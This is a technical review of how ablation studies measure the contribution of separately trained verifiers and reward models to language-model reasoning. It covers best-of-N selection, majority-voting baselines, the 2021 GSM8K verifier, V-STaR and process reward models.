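# Separately trained verifiers and reward models in language-model systems: what ablation studies show

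## What a verifier does and how its contribution is measured

In a system built on a language model, a verifier is a model or program that judges whether a candidate answer is correct. The language model that writes the candidates is the generator (some papers call it the solver or the policy). Language models choose each word partly at random, so one model given the same question eight times can write eight different solutions, some right and some wrong. A verifier gives the system a way to choose among them. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used one network to write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and a separately trained network to score them, and the system returned the highest-scoring solution. Much later work uses variations of this arrangement.

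A generator paired with a verifier often performs much better than the generator alone, but the source of the improvement is harder to identify. Adding a verifier usually means drawing more samples and using more computation, and it introduces a second model that may simply be better at the task. Researchers try to separate these effects with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and hold the rest fixed. When that component is a verifier, the result depends heavily on what replaces it.

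### Ways of joining the two models

In best-of-N, the generator writes N complete solutions, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Majority voting, which many researchers call self-consistency, takes the same N solutions and returns the most common final answer. It needs no verifier, so it is the natural baseline for best-of-N.

In resampling, the generator writes an answer, the verifier accepts or rejects it, and the generator tries again after a rejection. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, allowed up to ten attempts and kept the last one if the verifier had accepted none. With unlimited attempts, accuracy approaches the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The researchers call the difference between this precision and the generator's own accuracy the verifier gain.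 Suppose a generator is right half the time, and its verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 40 right ones and 10 wrong ones, which are false positives. Its precision is therefore 80%, and further attempts cannot raise the system's accuracy above that.

A verifier can also be used before any answer is complete. The generator proposes several next steps, the verifier scores them, the system keeps the best one or the best few, and the generator continues from there. The steps may be lines of reasoning or, in a software agent, actions. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) lists searches over both kinds of step. When the generator develops one answer at length, the verifier can instead determine when to stop. *Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models* (2025) presents this use alongside selection.

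Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, study a looser coupling that they call review, in which a second model reads the generator's answer and writes the final one, keeping or correcting the original. Unlike best-of-N, review can therefore return an answer that the generator never wrote.

### Kinds of verifier

A reward model is trained to give a text a numerical score. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, and its training labels record only whether the final answer was right. A process reward model scores each step, and the system combines these scores into one, for instance by multiplying them or taking the lowest.

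Final-answer labels are easy to collect because a script can compare each answer with a key. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists fast collection and clear annotation among their advantages. However, Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning, and final-answer labels mark those as correct too. Step labels avoid this problem, but a person or an automated method has to judge each step. Researchers at DeepMind introduced the idea in 2022, and in 2023 OpenAI trained a process reward model on a larger set of human step annotations.

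Verifiers also differ in what they output. A discriminative verifier gives only a score, while a generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Writing out the reasoning uses more tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), but it lets a person inspect the reasoning. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) both make roughly this distinction. Either kind of output can be combined with either kind of label. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) trained all four combinations under one protocol and compared them across 14 domains.

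Some verifiers are not neural networks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) treats unit tests, majority votes, reward models and general-purpose models acting as judges within one framework, because each accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones.

### Three senses of "independently trained"

Researchers describe verifiers as separate, external or independent, and those words can mean three different things. A verifier has separate weights if it has its own learned parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It has separate training if it was trained on different data from the generator or for a different objective, such as labeling solutions right or wrong instead of writing them. It belongs to a separate family if it and the generator descend from different pretrained models, usually from different companies.

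The 2021 verifier had its own weights and training objective, but both it and the generator started from models in the GPT-3 family, by default of the same size. Cobbe and colleagues separated the two networks to limit the generator's training and prevent overfitting, not to obtain independent judgment. They thought one network could in principle do both jobs.

Some recent systems have less separation than that. The strongest configuration tested in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) used one 14-billion-parameter model both to solve the problems and to judge the steps, in separate calls. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) likewise used a single model to generate, verify, repair and reselect within each experiment. Both systems perform verification, but the verifier shares all its weights with the generator.

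Studies that use a second model tend to vary one kind of independence or several together. Lu and colleagues varied the model family, but they counted a base model and its post-trained version as two families, so a pair with the same pretraining can count as cross-family. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, used a checker that differed from the generators in family, in size (116.8 billion parameters against 4 to 12 billion) and in whether it had reasoning training. They write that they cannot tell which difference matters.

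In both of those studies, the checker was an off-the-shelf model prompted to check, with no training as a verifier. Zhang and Shrestha also leave trained verifiers out of scope. Several of the most carefully controlled comparisons of 2025 and 2026 concern prompted general-purpose models, so their findings may or may not carry over to a verifier trained on thousands of labeled solutions.

Two models separated in all three ways may still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns models that write and test software, argues that systems built on the same base model, or trained on the same public text, share blind spots even if separate organizations build them. It recommends measuring independence on the actual pair of models. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B come from different companies, yet their success rates on individual mathematics problems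 correlate at 0.80. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

### Candidate opportunity and selection loss

The accounting that best fits best-of-N comes from robotics. Hong, Pesaranghader and Yun (2026), in *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute*, let a simulated robot choose among several planned grasps of a moving bottle. They write f(a) for the probability that candidate a succeeds, and compare the verifier's choice with a candidate picked at random from the same pool:

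gain over a random candidate = candidate opportunity − selection loss

Candidate opportunity is the success rate of the best candidate in the pool minus the pool's average. Selection loss is the success rate of the best candidate minus that of the one the verifier chose. Subtracting selection loss from candidate opportunity gives the success rate of the verifier's choice minus the pool's average, because the best candidate's success rate cancels out.

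When answers are either right or wrong, the best candidate's accuracy equals coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the N candidates is correct (also written pass@N). The average over the pool is single-sample accuracy. Opportunity is then coverage minus single-sample accuracy, and selection loss is coverage minus the accuracy of the verifier's picks. Coverage cancels when selection loss is subtracted from opportunity, so the equation is true by arithmetic and cannot by itself explain anything, but it does separate the generator's contribution from the verifier's selection loss.

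Coverage is also an upper bound on the accuracy of any method that only selects among candidates. Tomihari and Ichikawa prove this by noting that the selected candidate can be correct only if at least one candidate is correct, so average accuracy across problems cannot exceed coverage. The proof does not assume that samples or errors are independent. A stronger verifier can bring accuracy closer to coverage, but increasing coverage depends only on the generator.

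Drawing more samples increases the opportunity for a verifier, which is the gap between coverage and the average candidate's accuracy. If a generator solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its coverage on that problem after N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one half, coverage is 50% after one try, 75% after two and about 94% after four, while the average candidate's accuracy stays at 50%. The opportunity therefore grows from zero to 44 points, regardless of the verifier. Coverage rises more slowly on real problem sets because the generator almost never solves some of the problems. On a set of 128 mathematics problems that Iyengar analyzed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on 27% of attempts, which would imply 96% coverage at ten tries if all the problems were equally hard. Coverage calculated from the per-problem success rates is only 61%, because the model almost never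 solves 44 of the problems.

The grasping experiment shows what this does to a headline figure. Hong and colleagues froze a trained verifier and enlarged only the pool. Success rose from 47.5% with one candidate to 57.5% with two, 63.9% with four, 66.9% with eight and 68.8% with sixteen. The verifier at the end of that series was exactly the verifier at the start. Their estimate of the best available choice among sixteen was 85.4%, which puts opportunity at 37.9 points and selection loss at 16.6. (A grasp can succeed by luck, so they chose the best candidate on two runs and scored it on a third; choosing and scoring on the same run would have inflated the ceiling.)

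Larger pools do not help every verifier. A neural verifier that the same team trained directly on success labels peaked at two candidates and fell to 43.7% with the full pool, below random choice. A larger pool contains more good candidates but also more bad ones that can score highly. Because pool size has both effects, comparing one verifier's best-of-16 result with another's best-of-64 result does not show which verifier is better.

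Two studies outside robotics had answer pools with similar opportunity but very different losses. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a generator wrote eight answers to each of 1,837 questions about videos. Single-sample accuracy was 55.6% and coverage was 78.8%, an opportunity of 23.2 points. The best verifier's picks were 62.0% accurate, a gain of 6.4 points. Agrawal and colleagues drew four samples per problem on a set built from MATH-500, in which half the problems were altered versions of the originals. Single-sample accuracy was 51.6% and coverage was 68.8%, an opportunity of 17.2 points. The picks of a stronger model judging freely were 66.0% accurate, a gain of 14.4 points.

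The mathematics judge looks far better on this accounting, but that doesn't show it is better at choosing. It may have been able to solve most of the problems itself, which the decomposition doesn't measure.

### Controls for a causal claim

Attributing a gain to a verifier requires knowing how the system would have performed without it, and "without it" can reasonably mean several things.

**Random selection** is the weakest baseline. Its expected accuracy equals single-sample accuracy, so reporting it takes no extra work. A verifier can still fail to beat it, as the grasping verifier did.

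**A perfect selector**, which uses the answer key to choose among samples, sets the upper end of the scale. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports both ends for a fixed pool of 512 problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics set that Cobbe and colleagues released, with 32 samples per problem from a small base model. Single samples were right 20.9% of the time, majority voting 45.5%, and a perfect selector 77.2%. Voting therefore gained 24.6 of the 56.3 available points without a verifier. A study that compared its verifier only with a single sample would have credited those points to the verifier.

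A verifier's measured contribution also depends on which problems are scored. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) scores selectors only on problems whose samples include both a right and a wrong answer, because every selector gets the same result on all other problems. On such problems in Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, selection error was 24.7% with majority voting and 3.1% with the paper's verifier. This is a fair comparison of selectors, but the error rate of the whole system would also count the problems where every sample is wrong.

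**Majority voting at matched compute** is a stricter comparison. Both methods get the same total computation, including the verifier's share, so majority voting gets extra samples in place of a verifier. Gupta and colleagues calculated the equivalent number of samples for a verifier that rewrites a solution into steps, judges the steps, and either certifies the answer or declines to. It used an average of 44,761 output tokens per problem, about as many as eight samples from the generator at 5,284 tokens each. Counting the tokens each model reads as well, the equivalent was about nineteen samples.

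On 100 graduate-level science questions, the generator's first answers were right 56.3% of the time. Certified answers were right 87.6% of the time, but the system certified only 35% of attempts. Voting can also be selective, by answering only when enough samples agree. Eight-sample voting, set to answer 35 of the 100 questions, got 82.9% of them right. Certification's advantage was therefore 31 points over first answers but less than five over selective voting, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to +18.5. The authors acknowledge that this comparison doesn't show which of the two methods is more accurate. They used multiple-choice questions because voting needs answers that a program can match, and equal algebraic expressions can be written differently.

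Other second models pass this test. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a supervising model criticizes the generator's steps in words, and the full method beat voting at matched compute by 5.0 points on a science benchmark and 8.3 on a programming one. Extra sampling does not explain those margins, but a more capable supervisor might, because the comparison includes the generator alone, the vote and a cruder form of critique, but not the supervisor solving the problems itself.

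**The verifier answering alone** is the control for that. When Zhang and Shrestha had Qwen3-8B review Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics answers, accuracy was 33.2 points higher than Llama's but 6.4 points lower than Qwen's without seeing those answers. They call this kind of gain capability transfer, as opposed to verification. *Selecting or Solving?* defines the corresponding difference in best-of-N, the Selection Increment, as the verifier's accuracy when choosing among candidates minus its accuracy with the candidates withheld.

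Researchers have often skipped this control. Zhang and Shrestha tabulate the closest earlier work, including four studies that paired different models. One of the four made the comparison only where the generator was the stronger model, two made it for a single case or pair, and one did not make it. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their own study lacks both this control and voting at matched compute. The control would have been uninformative on their altered problems, because a problem entered the set only after the checker had solved it.

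A reward model proper, or discriminative verifier, outputs a number and cannot answer questions, so researchers cannot run it alone. The closest substitute is to train the model it started from to solve the same problems and measure how well that model does.

**Replacing the verdict with an extra sample** isolates the effect of the verifier's feedback. When a verifier rejects an answer and the generator tries again, part of any improvement comes from the second try. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) includes a small comparison of this kind in numerical mathematics. After a failed proposal, the checker accepted 20 of 42 proposals (48%) that the model had revised using feedback and 25 of 55 (45%) that it had written afresh. This is no detectable difference, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate one.

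For selection, the equivalent measure is how much one more sample would add to the vote. Agrawal and colleagues estimated this from stored samples. Going from three samples to four added 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points on their three benchmarks, and the gains were shrinking as samples were added. They doubt that four more samples would match their verifier's gain of about five points, but say they have not shown this.

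A stricter variant is a placebo, in which the system receives feedback of the usual form and length but about a different problem. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) does this in formal theorem proving by replacing the proof checker's error message with one from a different problem. Even this control can fail. With one prover, the replacement matched for length and error type was identical to the true message on 37 of 137 problems.

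### An invented example

The numbers below are made up. A generator draws several samples for each of 100 problems, and a verifier picks one sample per problem. The picked sample is correct for 66 of the problems.

| What the system returns | Correct out of 100 | Lead of the verifier's picks |
|---|---|---|
| A single sample, or a random candidate | 50 | 16 |
| Majority vote over the same samples | 60 | 6 |
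| Majority vote at matched compute | 61 | 5 |
| The verifier's own answer, no candidates shown | 65 | 1 |
| A perfect selector (coverage) | 80 | −14 |

The opportunity is 80 − 50 = 30 problems, the selection loss is 80 − 66 = 14, and the gain over a random candidate is 66 − 50 = 16. Voting without a verifier would have achieved 10 of those 16, and using the verifier's computation for more samples would have added one more. That leaves a gain of 5, nearly all of which disappears when the system is compared with the second model working alone.

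A paper could truthfully report any of the four gains, and which one matters depends on the decision being made. Someone who can already call the second model should look at the gain of 1, and should probably drop the generator. If the verifier is a small scoring network that cannot write answers, the fourth row cannot be measured in that form, and the gain of 5 is the relevant one.

With 100 problems, the statistical significance of a lead also depends on how it arises. Agrawal and colleagues count fixes, where the vote was wrong and the verifier's pick was right, separately from breaks, where the reverse happened. A lead of 6 over the vote could come from 6 fixes and no breaks, which gives p = 0.03 on an exact McNemar test (a test on the problems where two methods disagree), or from 16 fixes and 10 breaks, which gives p = 0.33. The lead of 1 over the verifier alone gives p = 1 regardless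 of the number of fixes and breaks.

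## The 2021 verifier for grade-school mathematics

In 2021 a large language model could write fluent solutions to school arithmetic problems, but its answers were usually wrong. Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, pointed out that a model writing word by word has no way to correct its errors, so one early slip can ruin a solution. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on examples of the task, improved accuracy only slowly as models grew. Extrapolating roughly from their results, they estimated that a fine-tuned model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of their problems, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3. They proposed verification as a way to improve accuracy without needing such a large model.

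They also built the test, GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems written by people, with roughly 7,500 for training and the rest for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, 16 people share four batches of two dozen cookies equally, so each gets 6 (4 × 24 = 96, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6). Every problem comes with a written solution and a whole-number answer. When contractors solved a sample of the finished problems again, they still disagreed on 1.7% of them, which the team took as the share with serious errors or ambiguities.

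### The recipe

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the training problems and their written solutions for two epochs, meaning two passes through the data. This model is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions from the generator for each training problem, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Label a solution correct if its final answer matches the key, and incorrect otherwise.
4. Train a second model, the verifier, for one epoch to predict these labels.
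5. For each test problem, sample 100 new solutions, score them with the verifier and return the one with the highest score.

The 7,500 training problems yield about 750,000 labeled solutions. The verifier is a language model that starts from the generator's weights. It reserves one token in its vocabulary for scoring, and the score is the value it computes for that token, after a learned shift and rescaling.

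The team trained the generator and verifier as separate models so that it could stop training the generator after two epochs and keep its coverage high. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. When the team fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs, its accuracy with one answer per problem kept rising almost throughout, but its coverage with 100 answers peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. Repeated passes over the same data made the model overconfident and its samples less varied.

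The verifier needs much more training than the generator, which the team stopped training early to keep its solutions varied. The verifier's training data mixed labeled solutions with the original written ones in equal parts, which meant repeating each original about 100 times. A generator trained on the same mixture would presumably have lost that variety. Using separate networks let the team keep training the verifier after the generator's training had stopped.

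### What the ablations changed

The largest system, whose generator and verifier each had 175 billion parameters, solved 55% of the test problems. In its announcement, OpenAI said this was nearly twice the accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3 and reported that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. The 6-billion-parameter generator with its verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model answering alone. Cobbe and colleagues equated the benefit of adding the verifier to that of a thirtyfold increase in model size.

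"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" presents its ablation results as plotted curves and describes them in words, so this section gives the direction of most effects but not their size.

Verification gave a large boost, but only with enough training problems. The larger verifier needed fewer problems than the smaller one to overtake fine-tuning. The researchers think a verifier trained on a small set memorizes the correct answers before it learns anything general about correct reasoning. They repeated these runs three times, except for the 175-billion-parameter verifier, which they trained once.

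A verifier can give one score at the end of a solution or a running score after every token. Both kinds are trained on whether the final answer was right, so token-level scoring differs from step-level scoring. The token-level verifier learned more slowly but ended up better, and was still improving when the solution-level one had begun to overfit. The researchers suggested that scoring every token encourages the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorizing answers.

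In another experiment, dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, brought the solution-level verifier to about the same performance as the token-level one. It helped the token-level verifier only slightly. A simpler explanation for much of the token-level verifier's advantage may therefore be that token-level scoring reduced overfitting, which dropout could also do.

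By default, the verifier learned to predict the text of solutions (the language-modeling objective) as well as their correctness. It performed worse when trained on correctness alone, and slightly worse when it started from the original pretrained model instead of the generator. The researchers attributed both results to the fact that a verifier can better distinguish between the generator's solutions when it knows how the generator writes.

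A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Because small verifiers still worked well, the researchers inferred that verifiers may often rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking solutions thoroughly. The size comparison is weak evidence for this, because a larger generator produces more correct solutions and would have done better even if solutions were selected at random. Separating the two effects would require knowing how often each pool of solutions contained a correct one, and how often the verifier failed to pick a correct one when it was there.

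In the size experiment, a verifier much smaller than its generator still improved the results. A smaller model from the same family is normally a worse solver, so this gain is hard to attribute to the verifier being the better solver.

### More samples, and votes among the best

With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per test problem increased to 400, then fell. Beyond 400, the added errors in selection must have outweighed the added chance of having a correct solution to select. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, a problem that later work on reward models studied in detail. The team had trained the verifier on 100 solutions per problem, and also used 100 at test time because that captured most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation.

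"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" also reports results from taking a majority vote among the highest-scoring solutions instead of returning the one with the top score. With 100 solutions, counting only the top three to five worked best. With 3,200, the best number was about 30. Voting offers some protection against a wrong solution with an unusually high score, since its answer wins only if other solutions reach it too.

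If all 100 solutions vote, the verifier has no influence and the method is ordinary majority voting. Accuracy was highest when only the three to five top-ranked solutions voted, which suggests that the verifier's ranking improved on a plain count, but the team did not treat the full vote as a baseline or state its accuracy.

### What a single-answer baseline could show

The paper's main comparison is between the solution the verifier ranked highest out of 100 and a single answer from a fine-tuned model. A random pick from the 100 would have done no better than a single sample, so the verifier must have ranked solutions better than chance. The comparison doesn't show whether a trained verifier was needed, since choosing the most common answer might have achieved much of the same gain without one. Majority voting over sampled reasoning appeared only in 2022.

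The equivalence to a thirtyfold larger model also excludes the computation needed to answer each question. A model's computation per token is roughly proportional to its parameter count, so writing 100 solutions with a 6-billion-parameter model and scoring them with another takes about seven times the computation of writing one solution with a 175-billion-parameter model. The smaller system does need less memory and less computation to train.

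Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the missing comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and drew 96 solutions per problem. A single answer was right 58.9% of the time, a majority vote 77.7%, and a vote weighted by an outcome reward model 85.2%. The weighted vote adds up the reward model's scores for solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Returning the single top-scored solution, as in 2021, was about one percentage point less accurate than the weighted vote.

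Of the 26.3 points between a single answer and the full system, voting accounts for 18.8 and the reward model for 7.5.

The same comparison is available for four versions of the DeepMind generator:

| Preparation of the generator | Majority vote | With outcome reward model | Share of the vote's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58.5% | 72.2% | 33% |
| The same, then training on its own correct solutions | 76.5% | 83.4% | 29% |
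| Fine-tuning on human-written solutions | 77.7% | 85.2% | 34% |
| The same, then training on its own correct solutions | 79.8% | 85.8% | 30% |

The reward model's lead over voting shrinks from 13.7 points with the weakest generator to 6.0 with the strongest, but it removes about a third of the vote's errors each time. This is good evidence that a trained scorer contributes something that counting answers does not. However, the reward model used more compute, because Uesato and colleagues gave both methods 96 solutions and the reward model also had to read all of them. Reading them with a model of the same size takes about as much arithmetic as writing them, so a vote with the same compute would have had nearly 200 solutions.

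These proportions may not apply to the GPT-3 models of 2021, which were much weaker. But voting more than doubled the accuracy of the small base model mentioned earlier, whose single samples were about as accurate as those of the fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model of 2021 (20.6%). The two models differ too much in other ways for this to be more than suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that voting would have added little in 2021.

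### V-STaR and a fuller set of baselines

By 2024, comparisons of trained verifiers had become more careful. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) builds on methods in which a model solves training problems, trains on the solutions that reach the right answer, and discards the rest. V-STaR also uses the incorrect solutions, training the generator on the correct ones and a verifier on both kinds. It repeats this process three times, so the verifier is trained on mistakes from successively better generators.

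The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to one problem, one correct and one incorrect. For a problem x and a solution y, training defines a score

r(x, y) = β log [V(y | x) / G(y | x)]

where V(y | x) is the probability that the verifier assigns to the text of the solution, G(y | x) is the probability under a fixed fine-tuned generator, and β is a constant that controls how far the two may drift apart. Training increases the score of the correct solution relative to the incorrect one. This method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which researchers developed for training language models on human preferences. At test time the system ranks solutions by V(y | x) alone.

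Every method except plain fine-tuning was allotted 48 generated solutions per training problem. V-STaR used them in three rounds of 16. One baseline used all 48 in a single round, which isolates the effect of repeated rounds. Another trained a verifier on samples from the initial generator, much like the 2021 method. A third trained its generator iteratively, as V-STaR did, but used a majority vote instead of a verifier, so only the method of selection differed.

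With Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, V-STaR was more accurate than earlier self-improvement and verification methods, by 6 to 17 points on mathematics and 4 to 12 points on programming. Some of these comparisons have the same weakness as the 2021 one, because the self-improvement methods gave one answer while V-STaR chose among 64. The comparison with voting on GSM8K is fairer, although V-STaR again used more computation because it had to score every candidate. V-STaR was well ahead with up to 64 candidates, and its lead narrowed slightly with larger pools.

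One GSM8K problem shows how a verifier can select the correct answer when majority voting does not. A woman gives each of her 20 chickens three cups of feed a day. She has already given the flock 15 cups and then 25, and the problem asks how many cups she should give at the last meal. The most common answer was 2, from dividing the 40 cups already given by 20 chickens. V-STaR selected a solution that calculated the daily total of 60 cups and subtracted 40 to get 20. Taking more samples would not reliably make 20 the most common answer, because the generator tends to make this mistake.

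When tested as a generator, the verifier began to get worse at solving problems after a small number of training updates, while the accuracy of its selections rose considerably within 2,000 updates. The improvement in selection therefore did not come from the verifier becoming a better solver.

The version of the 2021 verifier trained by Hosseini's team did poorly. On GSM8K it could not make effective use of more than four candidates, while the original kept improving up to 400. The team trained LoRA adapters (small add-on sets of weights) instead of the whole network, so the poor result may be due more to that shortcut than to the 2021 recipe. They also found no benefit from combining verifier scores with voting, though both earlier teams had.

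They improved the measurement as well. Drawing k samples and checking the verifier's pick gives a noisy estimate of best-of-k accuracy, and repeating the draw many times is slow. They instead drew a larger pool of N solutions once, ranked it by verifier score, and calculated the average over every possible subset of size k:

best-of-k = [1 / C(N, k)] × Σ C(N − i − 1, k − 1) × αᵢ

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and αᵢ is 1 if the solution at rank i is correct and 0 if not, counting ranks from zero. The verifier picks the solution at rank i when the other k − 1 members of the subset all come from the N − i − 1 solutions ranked below it. In their example, ten solutions in ranked order are right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. For k = 4, the verifier picks a correct solution in 84 + 35 + 20 + 4 = 143 of the 210 subsets, or 68%,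 compared with 50% for a solution chosen at random.

### GSM8K scores now

A verifier can add little to current models' accuracy on GSM8K. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found an average single-answer accuracy of 94.85%, with every model between 93.9% and 95.6%. Memorized answers do not seem to explain the scores, since the average was 95.20% on new versions of the problems with different numbers and wording.

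Flaws in the test probably cause some of the remaining errors. In a separate check, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed 2.12% of the original problems but only 0.76% of the rewritten ones, which Cheng and colleagues treat as a sign of flawed questions or answer keys. The first figure is close to the 1.7% share of flawed problems estimated for GSM8K in 2021. With generators this accurate, even a perfect selector could gain only about five points on average, and part of that gain would come from matching wrong answers in the key. GSM8K can still show differences between verifiers when the generator is weak.

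## Step scores compared with final-answer scores and majority voting

The verifiers of 2021 and 2024 learned only whether a solution's final answer was right. A process reward model can also learn where a solution went wrong, and it can mark down one that reached the right answer by luck. For a system that returns one answer, this matters only if the model picks correct answers more often than both a final-answer scorer and a majority vote. In OpenAI's 2023 experiment, the process reward model beat both. Later results are much less favorable, partly because of how researchers obtained the step labels.

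### Human labels and automatic labels

For OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had human labelers read solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and mark each step positive, negative or neutral (technically valid but misleading or unhelpful). Labelers saw the right final answer but no reference solution, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team held out 500 of MATH's test problems for evaluation, a set now known as MATH-500, and trained on the remaining test problems and MATH's training problems.

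To make the most of the labelers' time, the team mainly showed them solutions that reached a wrong answer but that its current reward model scored highly. The model must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each of these. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced human labelers with sampling. To label a step, they cut the solution off after that step and had a language model, the completer, finish the solution eight times. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right final answer, and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that do. If three of the eight succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. The method needs only an answer key, and the team used it to label about 170,000 solutions to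 GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

Training is the same for both sources of labels. If a solution has K steps, yᵢ is the label of step i and rᵢ is the score the model gives it, training minimizes

loss = −Σ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)], summed over i = 1 to K

An outcome reward model can use the same formula with a single label for the whole solution.

### What the automatic labels measure

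Wang and colleagues define a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer, which is different from a correct step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team point out that training on continuation labels produces a value model, the reinforcement-learning term for a model that predicts future success. A completer can fail after a correct step because the rest of the problem is hard, or succeed after a wrong step by repairing or ignoring the mistake.

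A hard label marks a step correct if any of the eight continuations sampled from it reaches the right answer. If the completer succeeds from a step 10% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.9^8, or 43%, so a correct step has a 43% chance of being labeled incorrect. A step with a mistake that the completer repairs 10% of the time has a 57% chance of being labeled correct. Sampling more continuations makes correct steps less likely to be mislabeled but incorrect steps more likely to be.

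Wang and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand, and the hard labels agreed with their marks 86% of the time with four continuations per step. Agreement fell with more continuations, because more wrong steps led to the right answer by luck. The labels also became much less accurate when the model writing the continuations had not seen the questions in training. Whether a step is correct cannot depend on which model continues from it, so this is fairly direct evidence that the labels measure something other than correctness.

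The Qwen team trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three kinds of label and tested each in two ways. In the best-of-8 test, the reward model picked one of eight answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gave to each problem, and the results were averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. In ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on correct ones.

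| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model judging each step | the same 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Majority vote, no reward model | none | 66.2% | not applicable |

The two tests rank the label sources in opposite orders. The best-of-8 scores differ by at most one point, but the model trained on human labels is far better at finding errors, despite having less than a third of the data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Best-of-N counts such a solution as a success, so rejecting it can lower a reward model's score but never raise it. When the team checked solutions with correct answers by hand, a substantial share had errors in their reasoning, and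 that share rose with the difficulty of the problems.

Researchers disagree about how to train on noisy estimates. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses the success fraction itself as the training target, on the grounds that an uncertain estimate near 0.5 then has less effect than a confident one. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between soft and hard labels before filtering their data. After they discarded every solution where a judging model and the continuations disagreed about the location of the error, hard labels were clearly better. Their explanation is that a soft label below 1 on a correct step trains the model to score correct steps too low. The same filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples in the table and raised error-finding to about the level reached with the judge's labels. *SCAN* (2025) also treats noise in continuation labels as a main obstacle, along with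 the computation needed to produce them.

### Combining the step scores

Besides the product and the minimum of the step scores, best-of-N can rank solutions by the score after the last step.

Lightman and colleagues treat each score as the probability that the step is correct, and multiply the scores to get the probability that every step is correct. This tends to give longer solutions lower scores. Ten steps scored 0.97 each give 0.74, while five steps scored 0.95 each give 0.77, so the shorter solution ranks higher even though each of its steps is less likely to be correct. Ranking solutions by their lowest step score would favor the longer one. The choice made little difference in their test of 500 problems, where the product got 78.2% right and the minimum 77.6%, a difference of three problems.

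Multiplying makes less sense for scores learned from continuations, because each score already estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed. Suppose the scores along a correct solution to a hard problem are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The product is 0.09 and the minimum is 0.2, even though the last score puts the chance of success at 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score for models trained on continuations. They report that it worked better for those models, while the product and minimum suited models trained on human or judge labels.

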